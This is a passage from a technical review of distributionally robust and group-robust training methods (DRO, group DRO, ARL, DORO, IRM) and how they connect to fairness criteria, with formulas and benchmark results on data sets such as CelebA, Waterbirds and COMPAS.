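These results concern the loss the developer trains on, but users of a classifier mostly care how often it is wrong. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that the difference between loss and error rate matters a great deal. The conference version appeared in 2018, at the same conference as the paper by Hashimoto and colleagues.

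Count the loss as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. An adversary who can reweight individual examples will move weight from the right answers to the mistakes, and it makes no difference which mistakes they are. For a chi-squared ball of radius *r*, a model with an error rate of ε has a worst-case error rate of

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{r\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)},$$

up to a maximum of 1. At a radius of 1, an average error of 10% becomes 40%, and an average error of 20% becomes 60%. A classifier with all its errors in one minority therefore ties with a classifier that makes the same number of errors spread across the population. Until the worst case reaches 100%, choosing a model by its robust error is the same as choosing it by its average error.

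Developers train classifiers on smoother losses, which penalize a confident mistake more than a less confident one. Hu and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the problem. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, DRO can give the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For binary classification with limited data and a model of limited flexibility, they prove that any model DRO training converges to is one that ERM could also converge to with some steeper loss. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers.

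Hu and colleagues compared DRO without groups to ERM, using linear models on eight data sets. DRO had a higher average error than ERM on all eight. After an adverse change in class proportions, DRO had a lower error than ERM on only two.

The proofs rule out a general guarantee, but DRO may still help in some cases. A simple model can't fit everyone, so a steeper loss may lead to a different compromise between groups, as it did in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation. They accept that the bound can be loose for classification errors but point out that it remains a valid upper limit on the worst group's loss.

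Hu and colleagues propose restricting the adversary. The developer sorts the training data into groups, and the adversary may change only the proportions of the groups. This approach is close to what later became group DRO, and it requires the group labels that Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to do without. On the Adult data set, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income, the error after an adverse change in class proportions was 30.4% for both ERM and unrestricted DRO. The restriction lowered this error to 19.1% but raised average error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

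### Rawls and the worst-off

Hashimoto and colleagues base their case for minimax fairness on the philosopher John Rawls, treating accurate predictions as a resource to distribute. Rawls's difference principle favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. He argued that this arrangement is stable as well as fair, since even the worst-off have reason to support it. This is almost literally true in the retention model, because minority users who get good service stay.

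They acknowledge that their approach inherits the criticisms of Rawls and don't try to settle the debate. Altham objected in 1973 that Rawls's principle concerns an abstract worst-off group rather than actual demographic groups or individuals. Mueller and colleagues objected to its extreme aversion to risk. Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with diminishing returns, in which everyone's gains count, but gains to people who are badly off count for more.

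Altham's point is especially damaging for DRO without labels, because its worst-off group may be a collection of unrelated people with high losses. The result of Hu and colleagues also suggests that in classification the method is closer to Harsanyi's position than to Rawls's, because minimizing the average of a steeper loss gives people the model serves badly more weight, but not absolute priority.

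The term "Rawlsian" has since been used more loosely. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes Rawlsian fairness as improving outcomes for the least advantaged, but its formula minimizes the variance of utility between groups, which is a kind of parity.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti and colleagues tried to restrict the adversary without group labels. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), assumes that membership of a real group tends to correlate with other information in the data, as race does with postcode. Random labelling errors have no such pattern. An adversary limited to a simple rule based on each example's features and label should therefore find high-loss groups more easily than scattered errors.

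ARL trains two models in alternation. The learner *h* makes the predictions. The adversary *f* assigns each example a number between 0 and 1, which the method converts into a weight:

$$\min_{h}\max_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \lambda_i = 1+n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)}.$$

The adversary adjusts *f* to increase the weighted loss, and the learner adjusts *h* to reduce it. Adding 1 ensures every example still contributes to the loss. A more flexible adversary can pick out smaller groups, but it can also single out individual outliers. A linear adversary worked best on the small data sets in the paper.

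Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC for the worst protected group, averaged over ten runs. They tuned ARL without any group information. They tried tuning DRO in two ways, using the procedure of Hashimoto and colleagues and choosing the settings with the best overall AUC.

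| Data set and task | ERM | DRO | DRO tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC: law school admission | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL beats DRO on all three data sets, but it beats ERM by at most 1.4 points and does worse than ERM on COMPAS. DRO does much worse than ERM on two of the three. On Adult and LSAC, ARL has a higher worst-group AUC than a standard method that uses group labels to give smaller groups more weight. On Adult and COMPAS, a method that equalizes error rates between groups narrows the gaps but leaves the worst group with a lower AUC than ARL does.

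Lahoti and colleagues explain the COMPAS result partly by how hard it is to recognize the groups. A linear model could predict race from the other data with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. High accuracy is easy to achieve when most people belong to one group, so these numbers may exaggerate the difference. The researchers also suspect that the COMPAS labels are noisy.

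To test the effect of noise, they flipped a growing share of the labels in the Adult training data and measured the AUC for women. With DRO set to protect groups of at least 20%, DRO and ARL performed almost equally until the share of wrong labels passed 20%, when DRO's AUC dropped sharply. ARL also got worse with more noise, because its adversary, too, raises the weight of examples that the learner gets wrong, whether the error is in the prediction or the label.

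### Outliers

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested whether outliers explain why DRO often performs poorly. On COMPAS, both CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became inaccurate and unstable again, while ERM was barely affected. The removal alone would be weak evidence, since it may also have removed people from a badly served minority. The label flipping is more convincing because the researchers added the errors themselves.

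Their method, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), discards the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. They tested it on COMPAS and two larger data sets, CelebA and CivilComments. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the CivilComments task is to recognize toxic online comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

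| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improves on plain DRO in every case, though on CelebA the gain with the chi-squared ball is well within the margin of error. Zhai and colleagues see this as a positive answer to the question that Hashimoto and colleagues left open. But in the example where 20% of the data points have a loss of 1.0, setting ε to 20% would discard all of those points, whether they were mislabeled or came from a minority, and the robust risk would fall to 0.2.

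This concern is realistic for CelebA, whose smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. The best ε in one test was 0.5%, and other tests used 1%. At 1%, DORO could discard as many examples as the smallest group contains. The theoretical guarantee is of little help for a group this small. With 0.5% outliers, its limit on the group's average loss is at least 27 times σ, where σ is the assumed maximum of the root-mean-square loss on clean data. The group's share and σ alone imply a tighter limit of about 11 times σ.

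*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no formal guarantee of convergence and can fail even to estimate an average from contaminated data.

The settings that worked best were also far from the theoretical ones. In theory, α should equal the smallest group's share of the data, which is 0.8% on CelebA, but DORO did best there with α at about 25%. The guarantee for small groups therefore doesn't apply to the models that performed best.

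Zhai and colleagues trained without group labels but chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. This choice matters because accuracy varies so much during training. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between passes through the data was 21 points for CVaR and 9 for ERM. They tried several ways to choose a model without labels and found none satisfactory. Part of the gain in the table may therefore come from the labels.

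### Fairness without demographics in 2025 and 2026

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost when group labels are missing. It compares methods by their accuracy on the worst of 16 combinations of identity and label. ERM reached about 2%, CVaR 23% and chi-squared DRO 25%, while a version of group DRO that used the group labels reached 52%. The two DRO methods without group labels achieved a little under half of group DRO's gain over ERM.

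Other researchers have moved away from optimizing for the worst case. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) uses attributes that correlate with the protected ones, and tries to reduce disparities between all groups. It reports better results than ARL on a data set of faces. Both methods depend on these correlations, so neither guarantees anything for a group that can't be detected in the available data.

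Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, use an algorithm to divide the population into groups and train a separate classifier for each. Their standard is that each group's classifier should be at least as accurate for that group as a shared classifier or any other group's classifier. This avoids the loss of average accuracy that DRO often requires. But the standard applies to the groups the method finds, which may not match any demographic group. This leaves the difficulty that led Hashimoto and colleagues to warn against use in lending.

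A small amount of labelled data may help more than a better-designed uncertainty set. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes a method that needs no group labels for the training data but uses labels for 3% to 15% of the validation data, depending on the data set. It uses part of this labelled data to train a model that predicts group membership, and the rest for tuning. The method outperformed the others in the comparison, which also need few or no labels. *Grad2Fair* (2026), which studies data about networks of people, warns that errors in predicted demographics limit how much such methods can improve fairness.

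Developers need group labels to show that a method works, even if it trains without them. Lahoti and colleagues name this as a limitation of the whole field, since a developer without demographic data can't measure how well a model serves each group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn estimates the race and ethnicity of its US members for this purpose. The system combines estimates from surnames and locations with a small survey in which members reported their own background, and it protects individual records with encryption and added noise. Such estimates can make a measured gap too large or too small if the model makes more mistakes on the people they misclassify.

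## Training for the worst labelled group, 2019 to 2021

When every training example has a group label, a developer can train for the group with the highest average loss instead of for whichever examples the model gets wrong. Hard or mislabeled examples then matter only as far as they raise their group's average loss. This method is called group DRO, and Sagawa and colleagues adapted it to large neural networks in 2019. Between 2019 and 2021, other researchers developed algorithms for the same objective as a way to make models fair.

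### How the group weights move

Group DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

where L<sub>g</sub> is the average loss on group g and the weights q<sub>g</sub> describe a mixture of the m groups. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.2 on one group and 1.0 on another. If the second group has weight *q*, the loss on the mixture is 0.2 + 0.8*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. With any number of groups, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, unless several groups tie for the highest.

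Training only on the worst group would not work, because another group would soon become the worst. Sagawa and colleagues instead adjust the weights and the model in alternation. With step size η, the new weight of each group is

$$q_g^{\text{new}}=\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{j} q_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

If both groups in the example start with a weight of 0.5 and the step size is 1, the numerators are 0.5 × e<sup>0.2</sup> ≈ 0.61 and 0.5 × e<sup>1.0</sup> ≈ 1.36. Dividing each by their sum, 1.97, gives new weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss, with each example's influence proportional to its group's weight. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.83 after the second step and 0.98 after the fifth. Normally the second group's loss falls as the model learns more from it, and its weight stops growing.

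The algorithm estimates the losses from small batches of examples. An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found that this could make training unstable. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

They prove that the method works when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, roughly a bowl shape with no misleading local minima. The gap to the best possible worst-group loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao and Li (2026) prove a guarantee for one non-convex case, a single artificial neuron, but this is still far from a guarantee for a whole network.

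A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance, for example by giving small groups more weight. In the convex case, some set of fixed weights always produces the same model as group DRO, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting results in 1.0.

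### Birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three data sets in which some attribute of the input is spuriously correlated with the label. Each combination of label and attribute is a group. The sizes of the largest groups come from Yang and colleagues.

| Data set | Task | Attribute | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 3,498 | 56 waterbirds on land |
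| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 71,629 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 67,376 | 1,521 pairs where the second sentence follows and contains a negation word |

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds are in front of a forest. In the validation and test data, half of each kind of bird is on each background. This even split makes the results on rare groups more reliable, but it also makes tuning easier than it would be for a developer whose validation data are as skewed as the training data.

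The algorithm treats a bird's background and a person's gender the same way, because it uses only each example's loss and group label. A developer can use the same code to stop a bird classifier from relying on the background and a face classifier from failing on blond men. This is the clearest case for the practical reading of the claim, that one method improves both fairness and robustness in real systems.

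The evidence for a link between fairness and robustness is still indirect. Sagawa and colleagues trained a separate model for each data set, so they did not show that one model can be both fairer to people and more robust to a new environment. The CelebA test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so they do not test performance in a new environment. The CelebA groups involve gender, but recognizing hair colour is not a decision that affects anyone's life.

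*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) combines the two aims in a medical example, where the groups are patients who have had different combinations of tests. It gives two reasons for using group DRO. Doctors may order different combinations in future, which would change the mix of groups. Even if they don't, a low average loss can hide poor predictions for patients with an unusual combination.

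### Why group DRO needed regularization

Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, a standard image network, for the photographs and BERT, a language model, for the sentences. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
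| Strong penalty on large parameters | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. These networks are overparameterized, which means they have enough parameters to fit every training example. If the loss on every example is close to zero, so is the average loss of every group, including the worst one. The ERM model is then already nearly optimal for the group DRO objective. The group weights also barely change, because the algorithm multiplies each by about e<sup>0</sup>, or 1.

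On CelebA, both models got at least 99.9% of the worst group right in the training data but only 41.1% in the test data. The problem was therefore poor generalization, meaning that what the models learned about this group didn't carry over to new photographs. This explanation doesn't cover Waterbirds, where group DRO gained 17 points even though both models fit the training data perfectly.

Regularization is any technique that limits how closely a model fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. The first adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss, which discourages large parameters. They raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. For the second, early stopping, they trained the image models for a single pass through the data instead of the standard 50 passes for CelebA and 300 for Waterbirds.

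A regularized model can't fit all of its training data, so the training method determines which examples it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM fit 95.7% of the training data but only 40.4% of the worst group, while group DRO fit 95.0% overall and 93.4% of the worst group. Regularization also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this improvement carried over to new photographs. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Early stopping also helped on MultiNLI, where the penalty did not.

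The contrast between 25.0% and 88.3% on CelebA exaggerates the benefit, because ERM did worse with early stopping than with standard training. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method's settings and included upweighting, which draws examples from every group equally often.

| Data set | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
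| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image data sets, most of the improvement came from giving the groups equal weight. Adjusting the weights during training added a further 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. MultiNLI provides better evidence for group DRO, since upweighting did slightly worse than ERM there. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized the rare group. Researchers later examined more closely how much balanced data and well-tuned ERM can achieve on their own.

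### Adjusting for group size

Even with regularization, small groups generalize worse than large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \Big\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

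Here n<sub>g</sub> is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a constant that the developer tunes. On Waterbirds, the best value of C was 2, which adds 2/√56 ≈ 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 2/√3,498 ≈ 0.03 to the loss of the largest. The smallest group therefore has a higher adjusted loss than the largest until its training loss is about 0.23 lower.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.9 points. With C set to 4, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse. The adjustment would not affect ERM, because adding a constant to the average loss doesn't change which model minimizes it.

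Group DRO can also tolerate some errors in how the developer defines the groups. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which brought the number of groups to 64. Group DRO trained with these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Developers who have only a proxy for the attribute they care about may therefore still benefit from group DRO, although lipstick is an unusually good proxy for gender in photographs of celebrities.

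### Larger networks and memorization

If fitting the training data too closely causes the problem, larger networks should make it worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), using upweighting because it is simpler to analyze than group DRO. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As they made the network wider, its average error fell, but its worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the best of the models large enough to fit all the training data had 42.4%.

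Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. One of their simulations illustrates this with 3,000 training examples and two kinds of features. The core features reflect the true label but are noisy. The spurious features are much clearer but match the label in only 90% of examples, so a model that relies on them has to memorize the other 300. Even the best use of the core features would misjudge about 16% of examples, so a model that relies on them has to memorize about 480. The spurious solution requires less memorization, but it fails on new members of the minority.

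Upweighting doesn't change this calculation, because a memorized example has almost no loss to multiply. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues show that upweighting leads to the same final model as ERM for a linear classifier that can separate all the training examples. They also prove that in an extreme case, with a majority of over 99.9% and very clear spurious features, a large enough linear model gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small model can keep this error below a quarter. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size does change the calculation, and a large network trained this way had a worst-group error of only 15.1% on CelebA.

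Developers get little warning of this from average accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, under ERM, relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on test data that resemble the training data.

### The same objective in fairness research

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, reached the same objective from a different problem, federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model but each keeps its own data. Phones may take part only while they are charging and online, so the training data may not represent the people who will use the model. Mohri and colleagues therefore train for the mixture of the devices' data on which the model performs worst. They note that the data could instead be grouped by protected class, such as race, and call the result "good-intent fairness". The paper presents the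 objective as an answer to both distribution shift and unfairness.

Mohri and colleagues tested their method on the Adult income data, treating 413 people with doctorates as one group and 32,148 people without as the other. Accuracy for people with doctorates rose from 69.6% to 71.5%, while average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. The method also improved results for the worst-performing type of clothing in a set of product images and for whichever of two kinds of text a language model handled worse. They warn that the method can't correct bias in the data. If women's recorded salaries reflect discrimination, a model that predicts those salaries accurately will reproduce it.

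They also show that when the new population isn't an exact mixture of the training groups, their limit on the loss grows by M times the distance to the nearest mixture. Here M is the highest possible loss, and the distance ranges from 0 to 2. At a distance of 1, the limit is at least M, so it guarantees nothing. The limit is also loose when any group is small, because it depends on the size of the smallest group. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that this is a common problem with phones, which typically have only a few hundred examples each.

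Diana and colleagues treat minimax fairness as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator starts by weighting each group by its share of the data. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss, and the regulator then multiplies each group's weight by e<sup>ηε</sup>, where ε is the group's loss. Group DRO uses the same exponential rule. The main difference is that the learner here fully retrains the model in every round instead of taking one small step. To make a prediction, the final algorithm chooses one of the models from all the rounds at random. Two people with identical records could therefore get different predictions if the algorithm chooses a model separately for each person.

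With K groups, ln K / (2δ²) rounds are enough to bring the largest group loss within δ of the best possible value. For four groups and a δ of 0.01, that is about 6,900 rounds, which is feasible for linear regression but takes a great deal of computation for a large network. The guarantee also requires the learner to find the exact best model in every round, which is possible for linear regression but generally not for minimizing classification errors.

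On the COMPAS data about reoffending, Diana and colleagues protected groups defined by race and by sex at the same time. Their minimax model had group error rates between about 29.5% and 32.5%. An algorithm that equalized the error rates brought every group to between 38% and 39%, which is higher than any group's rate under the minimax model. Diana and colleagues explain that only a model that was worse for everyone could reach equality here. They measured these errors on the training data, which would be a serious weakness for a large neural network but matters less for a simple classifier trained on 4,904 people with nine features each.

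Diana and colleagues also tested their method on bicycle rentals grouped by season and internet traffic grouped by protocol. They acknowledge that the traffic data raise no obvious fairness concerns, but say the method makes sense wherever a developer wants to improve results in the worst of several "contexts". These fairness researchers were applying their method to a problem that others would call robustness.

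### Who counts as a group

The largest improvements came when the groups were defined partly by the label. Martinez and colleagues predicted which intensive care patients would die, using eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Standard training reached 89.5% accuracy on average but only 19.0% on the worst group. Weighting the groups equally raised worst-group accuracy to 66.8%, and their minimax method raised it to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell to 76.2%. They included the outcome because the standard model did badly on patients who died, so much of this gain is in accuracy on a rare outcome rather than on a demographic group.

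On the Adult data, they defined groups only by gender and ethnicity. A standard linear model and its minimax version both had a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%. A theorem in their paper helps to explain this. If people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome whatever their group, a sufficiently flexible model can be the best possible model for every group at once, so minimax training has no trade-off to make between groups. Groups defined partly by the outcome can't meet this condition unless the features fully predict the outcome, because knowing the group also reveals the outcome.

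The failure on CelebA concerned blond men, not men in general, although it looks like a fairness result because the attribute is gender. If the groups had been men and women, the average for all men could have hidden the errors on blond men. Worst-group training may therefore do much less for a developer who has only demographic labels than the CelebA results suggest.

The methods also differ in whether they rule out making predictions worse for better-off groups when nobody gains, which the basic minimax objective allows.

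| Work | How it defines groups | Whether better-off groups may lose for no gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Label combined with an attribute | Yes |
| Mohri and colleagues | Sources of data or protected classes | Yes |
| Martinez and colleagues | Demographic attributes, sometimes with the outcome | No |
| Diana and colleagues | Demographic attributes or other contexts, which may overlap | Yes in the basic version, no in the extended version |

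Martinez and colleagues exclude such needless losses by definition. The extended version of Diana and colleagues' algorithm avoids them by choosing the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error below a chosen limit. A developer can raise the limit slightly if this greatly improves overall accuracy. These refinements would also be useful for robustness, since they could prevent a needless loss of accuracy on landbirds.

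### Very small groups and private data

Later work has shown that freely moving weights can cause problems in small data sets. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies group DRO to lung scans, with groups defined by gender and diagnosis. One group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has only five training examples. With a large step size, almost all the weight can fall on a single difficult group, so the method penalizes unequal weights. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* uses validation data to tune how far the weights may move. If the penalty is very strong, the method becomes ordinary upweighting, so these variants lie between upweighting and group DRO.

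Group DRO has a more basic conflict with differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record has little effect on the trained model. The usual method limits each example's influence on an update and adds random noise. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, point out that group DRO must give examples from small groups more influence than others. Their algorithm draws more examples from groups with high weights and adjusts the limit on each example's influence to keep the privacy guarantee the same.

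They tested it on CelebA with a different task, recognizing gender, and groups defined by gender and hair colour. Worst-group accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 34.0% for the next best private method and 16.7% for standard private training. On bank fraud data, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0.9% under standard private training to 46.3%, but a simpler private method that reweights the losses reached 44.9%. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues add that any method of this kind limits how much a very small group can contribute to training. They did not run into this limit in their experiments, but updates from other groups could outweigh those from an extremely small group.

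## Matching fairness criteria to methods for unseen environments, 2019 to 2022

Group DRO prepares a model for new mixtures of the groups in its training data, but the patients of a new hospital may not resemble any such mixture. From 2019, researchers tried looking for patterns that stay the same across all the training environments and may therefore hold in new ones. An environment is any source or condition of data, such as one hospital or one year. The requirement that patterns stay the same is closely related to the parity criteria of fairness research. This relation is a second formal link between group fairness and distribution shift, based on sameness across groups instead of worst-case loss.

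### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from photographs in which most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A standard model learns to recognize the landscape and then fails to recognize a cow on a beach. Suppose the cow pictures come from two countries, and 80% of them show pasture in one country and 90% in the other. The link between cows and pasture varies by country while the shape of a cow stays the same. Developers usually shuffle all their data together, which hides which feature is stable.

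Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the environments separate. It searches for a representation Φ, meaning a function that turns the input into the features used for prediction, such that the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. With the usual losses and a yes-or-no label Y, this amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid \Phi(X)=h,\ e\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid \Phi(X)=h,\ e'\big]$$

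for every value h of the representation and every pair of environments e and e′. Examples that look the same to the model must have the same chance of a positive label everywhere.

This condition is hard to impose exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^{2}\Big].$$

R<sub>e</sub> is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is positive if multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in some environment, which is a sign that a different classifier would have a lower loss there.

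Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that classifies every digit correctly has 75% accuracy. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

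Group DRO would not have solved this problem. In the two training environments, a model that predicts from colour is right at least 80% of the time and one that predicts from the digit only 75%, so the worst-case objective also favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under technical conditions, the solution to a worst-case objective over the training environments is also a stationary point of some fixed weighted average of their losses, meaning that no small change to the model would reduce that average. If using colour lowers every such average, worst-case training will also produce a model that uses colour.

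Their explanation of why some patterns are stable is causal. Suppose X<sub>1</sub> is a cause of Y and X<sub>2</sub> is an effect of it:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1).$$

The best prediction of Y from X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> is (X<sub>1</sub> + σ²X<sub>2</sub>)/(σ² + 1). This rule differs between environments, since the weight on X<sub>2</sub> is 0.91 where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20. The causal rule, which predicts Y by X<sub>1</sub> alone, is the same in both environments but much less accurate, with mean squared errors of 10 and 20 instead of about 0.91 and 0.95. But if someone holds X<sub>2</sub> fixed at 1,000, the error of the more accurate rule rises above 800,000, while the error of the causal rule doesn't change.

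IRM's guarantees are weak in the settings where developers most want them. The proof that invariance in the training environments carries over to new ones requires the number of training environments to grow with the number of input features. It covers linear models, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a version for nonlinear ones. In 2021, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* showed that the practical version of IRM can miss the right invariance even in simple problems, and can then do worse than ERM in new environments.

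### Reading environments as groups

In the dialogue that ends *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), a fictional student suggests treating groups of people as environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, identified the resulting fairness criterion as group sufficiency. IRM's condition becomes group sufficiency when e stands for a demographic group and Φ(X) is a single score. For loan applicants, this means that among those with the same score, the same share must repay in every group.

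Sufficiency requires that, among people with the same score, the same share in each group has the positive outcome. Calibration within groups is slightly stronger because it also requires that share to equal the score. If, in each group, 60% of loan applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, the score satisfies sufficiency at that value but is not calibrated. The lender can fix this by relabelling 0.7 as 0.6 for everyone.

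The two problems have the same formula but differ in what the developer knows when using the model. A lender who may use group membership can fit a separate calibrated score for each group, which satisfies sufficiency without giving up any useful information. A developer can't fit a score for a hospital that has supplied no data, so the model must rely on patterns that all the hospitals share. Creager and colleagues also cite a proof that ERM tends towards sufficiency on its own for models with convex losses. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but it suggests that a lender with a simple model and familiar groups needs to do little to satisfy sufficiency.

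Creager and colleagues matched several other methods in this way. The table uses their pairings and adds minimax fairness as the counterpart of group DRO.

| What the method does | Method for distribution shift | Fairness counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizes the highest average loss of any labelled group | Group DRO | Minimax fairness |
| Minimizes the highest average loss of any nearby distribution | DRO without group labels | Fairness without demographics |
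| Equalizes average loss across groups | Risk extrapolation | Equal group losses |
| Equalizes the share of positive labels among examples with the same representation | IRM | Group sufficiency |
| Equalizes predictions among examples with the same label | Class-conditional invariance | Equalized odds |
| Equalizes the overall distribution of predictions | Domain-adversarial training | Demographic parity |

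Class-conditional invariance requires a model to treat cows the same way in every environment, and likewise camels. Domain-adversarial training penalizes a representation if a second model can predict from it which environment an example came from. Fairness researchers had already borrowed such penalties to keep information about people's sex or race out of a model's representations. Creager and colleagues brought the search for unlabelled groups from fairness research to the study of unseen environments.

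*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) tested the practical reading by applying IRM to the recognition of toxic comments. IRM did better than ERM in both generalization and group fairness. This is more direct evidence for the practical reading than separate results on birds and faces, though it covers only one task. The paper describes the patterns IRM learned as invariant but probably not causal, so the improvement did not depend on finding the causes of toxicity.

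### Inferring the environments

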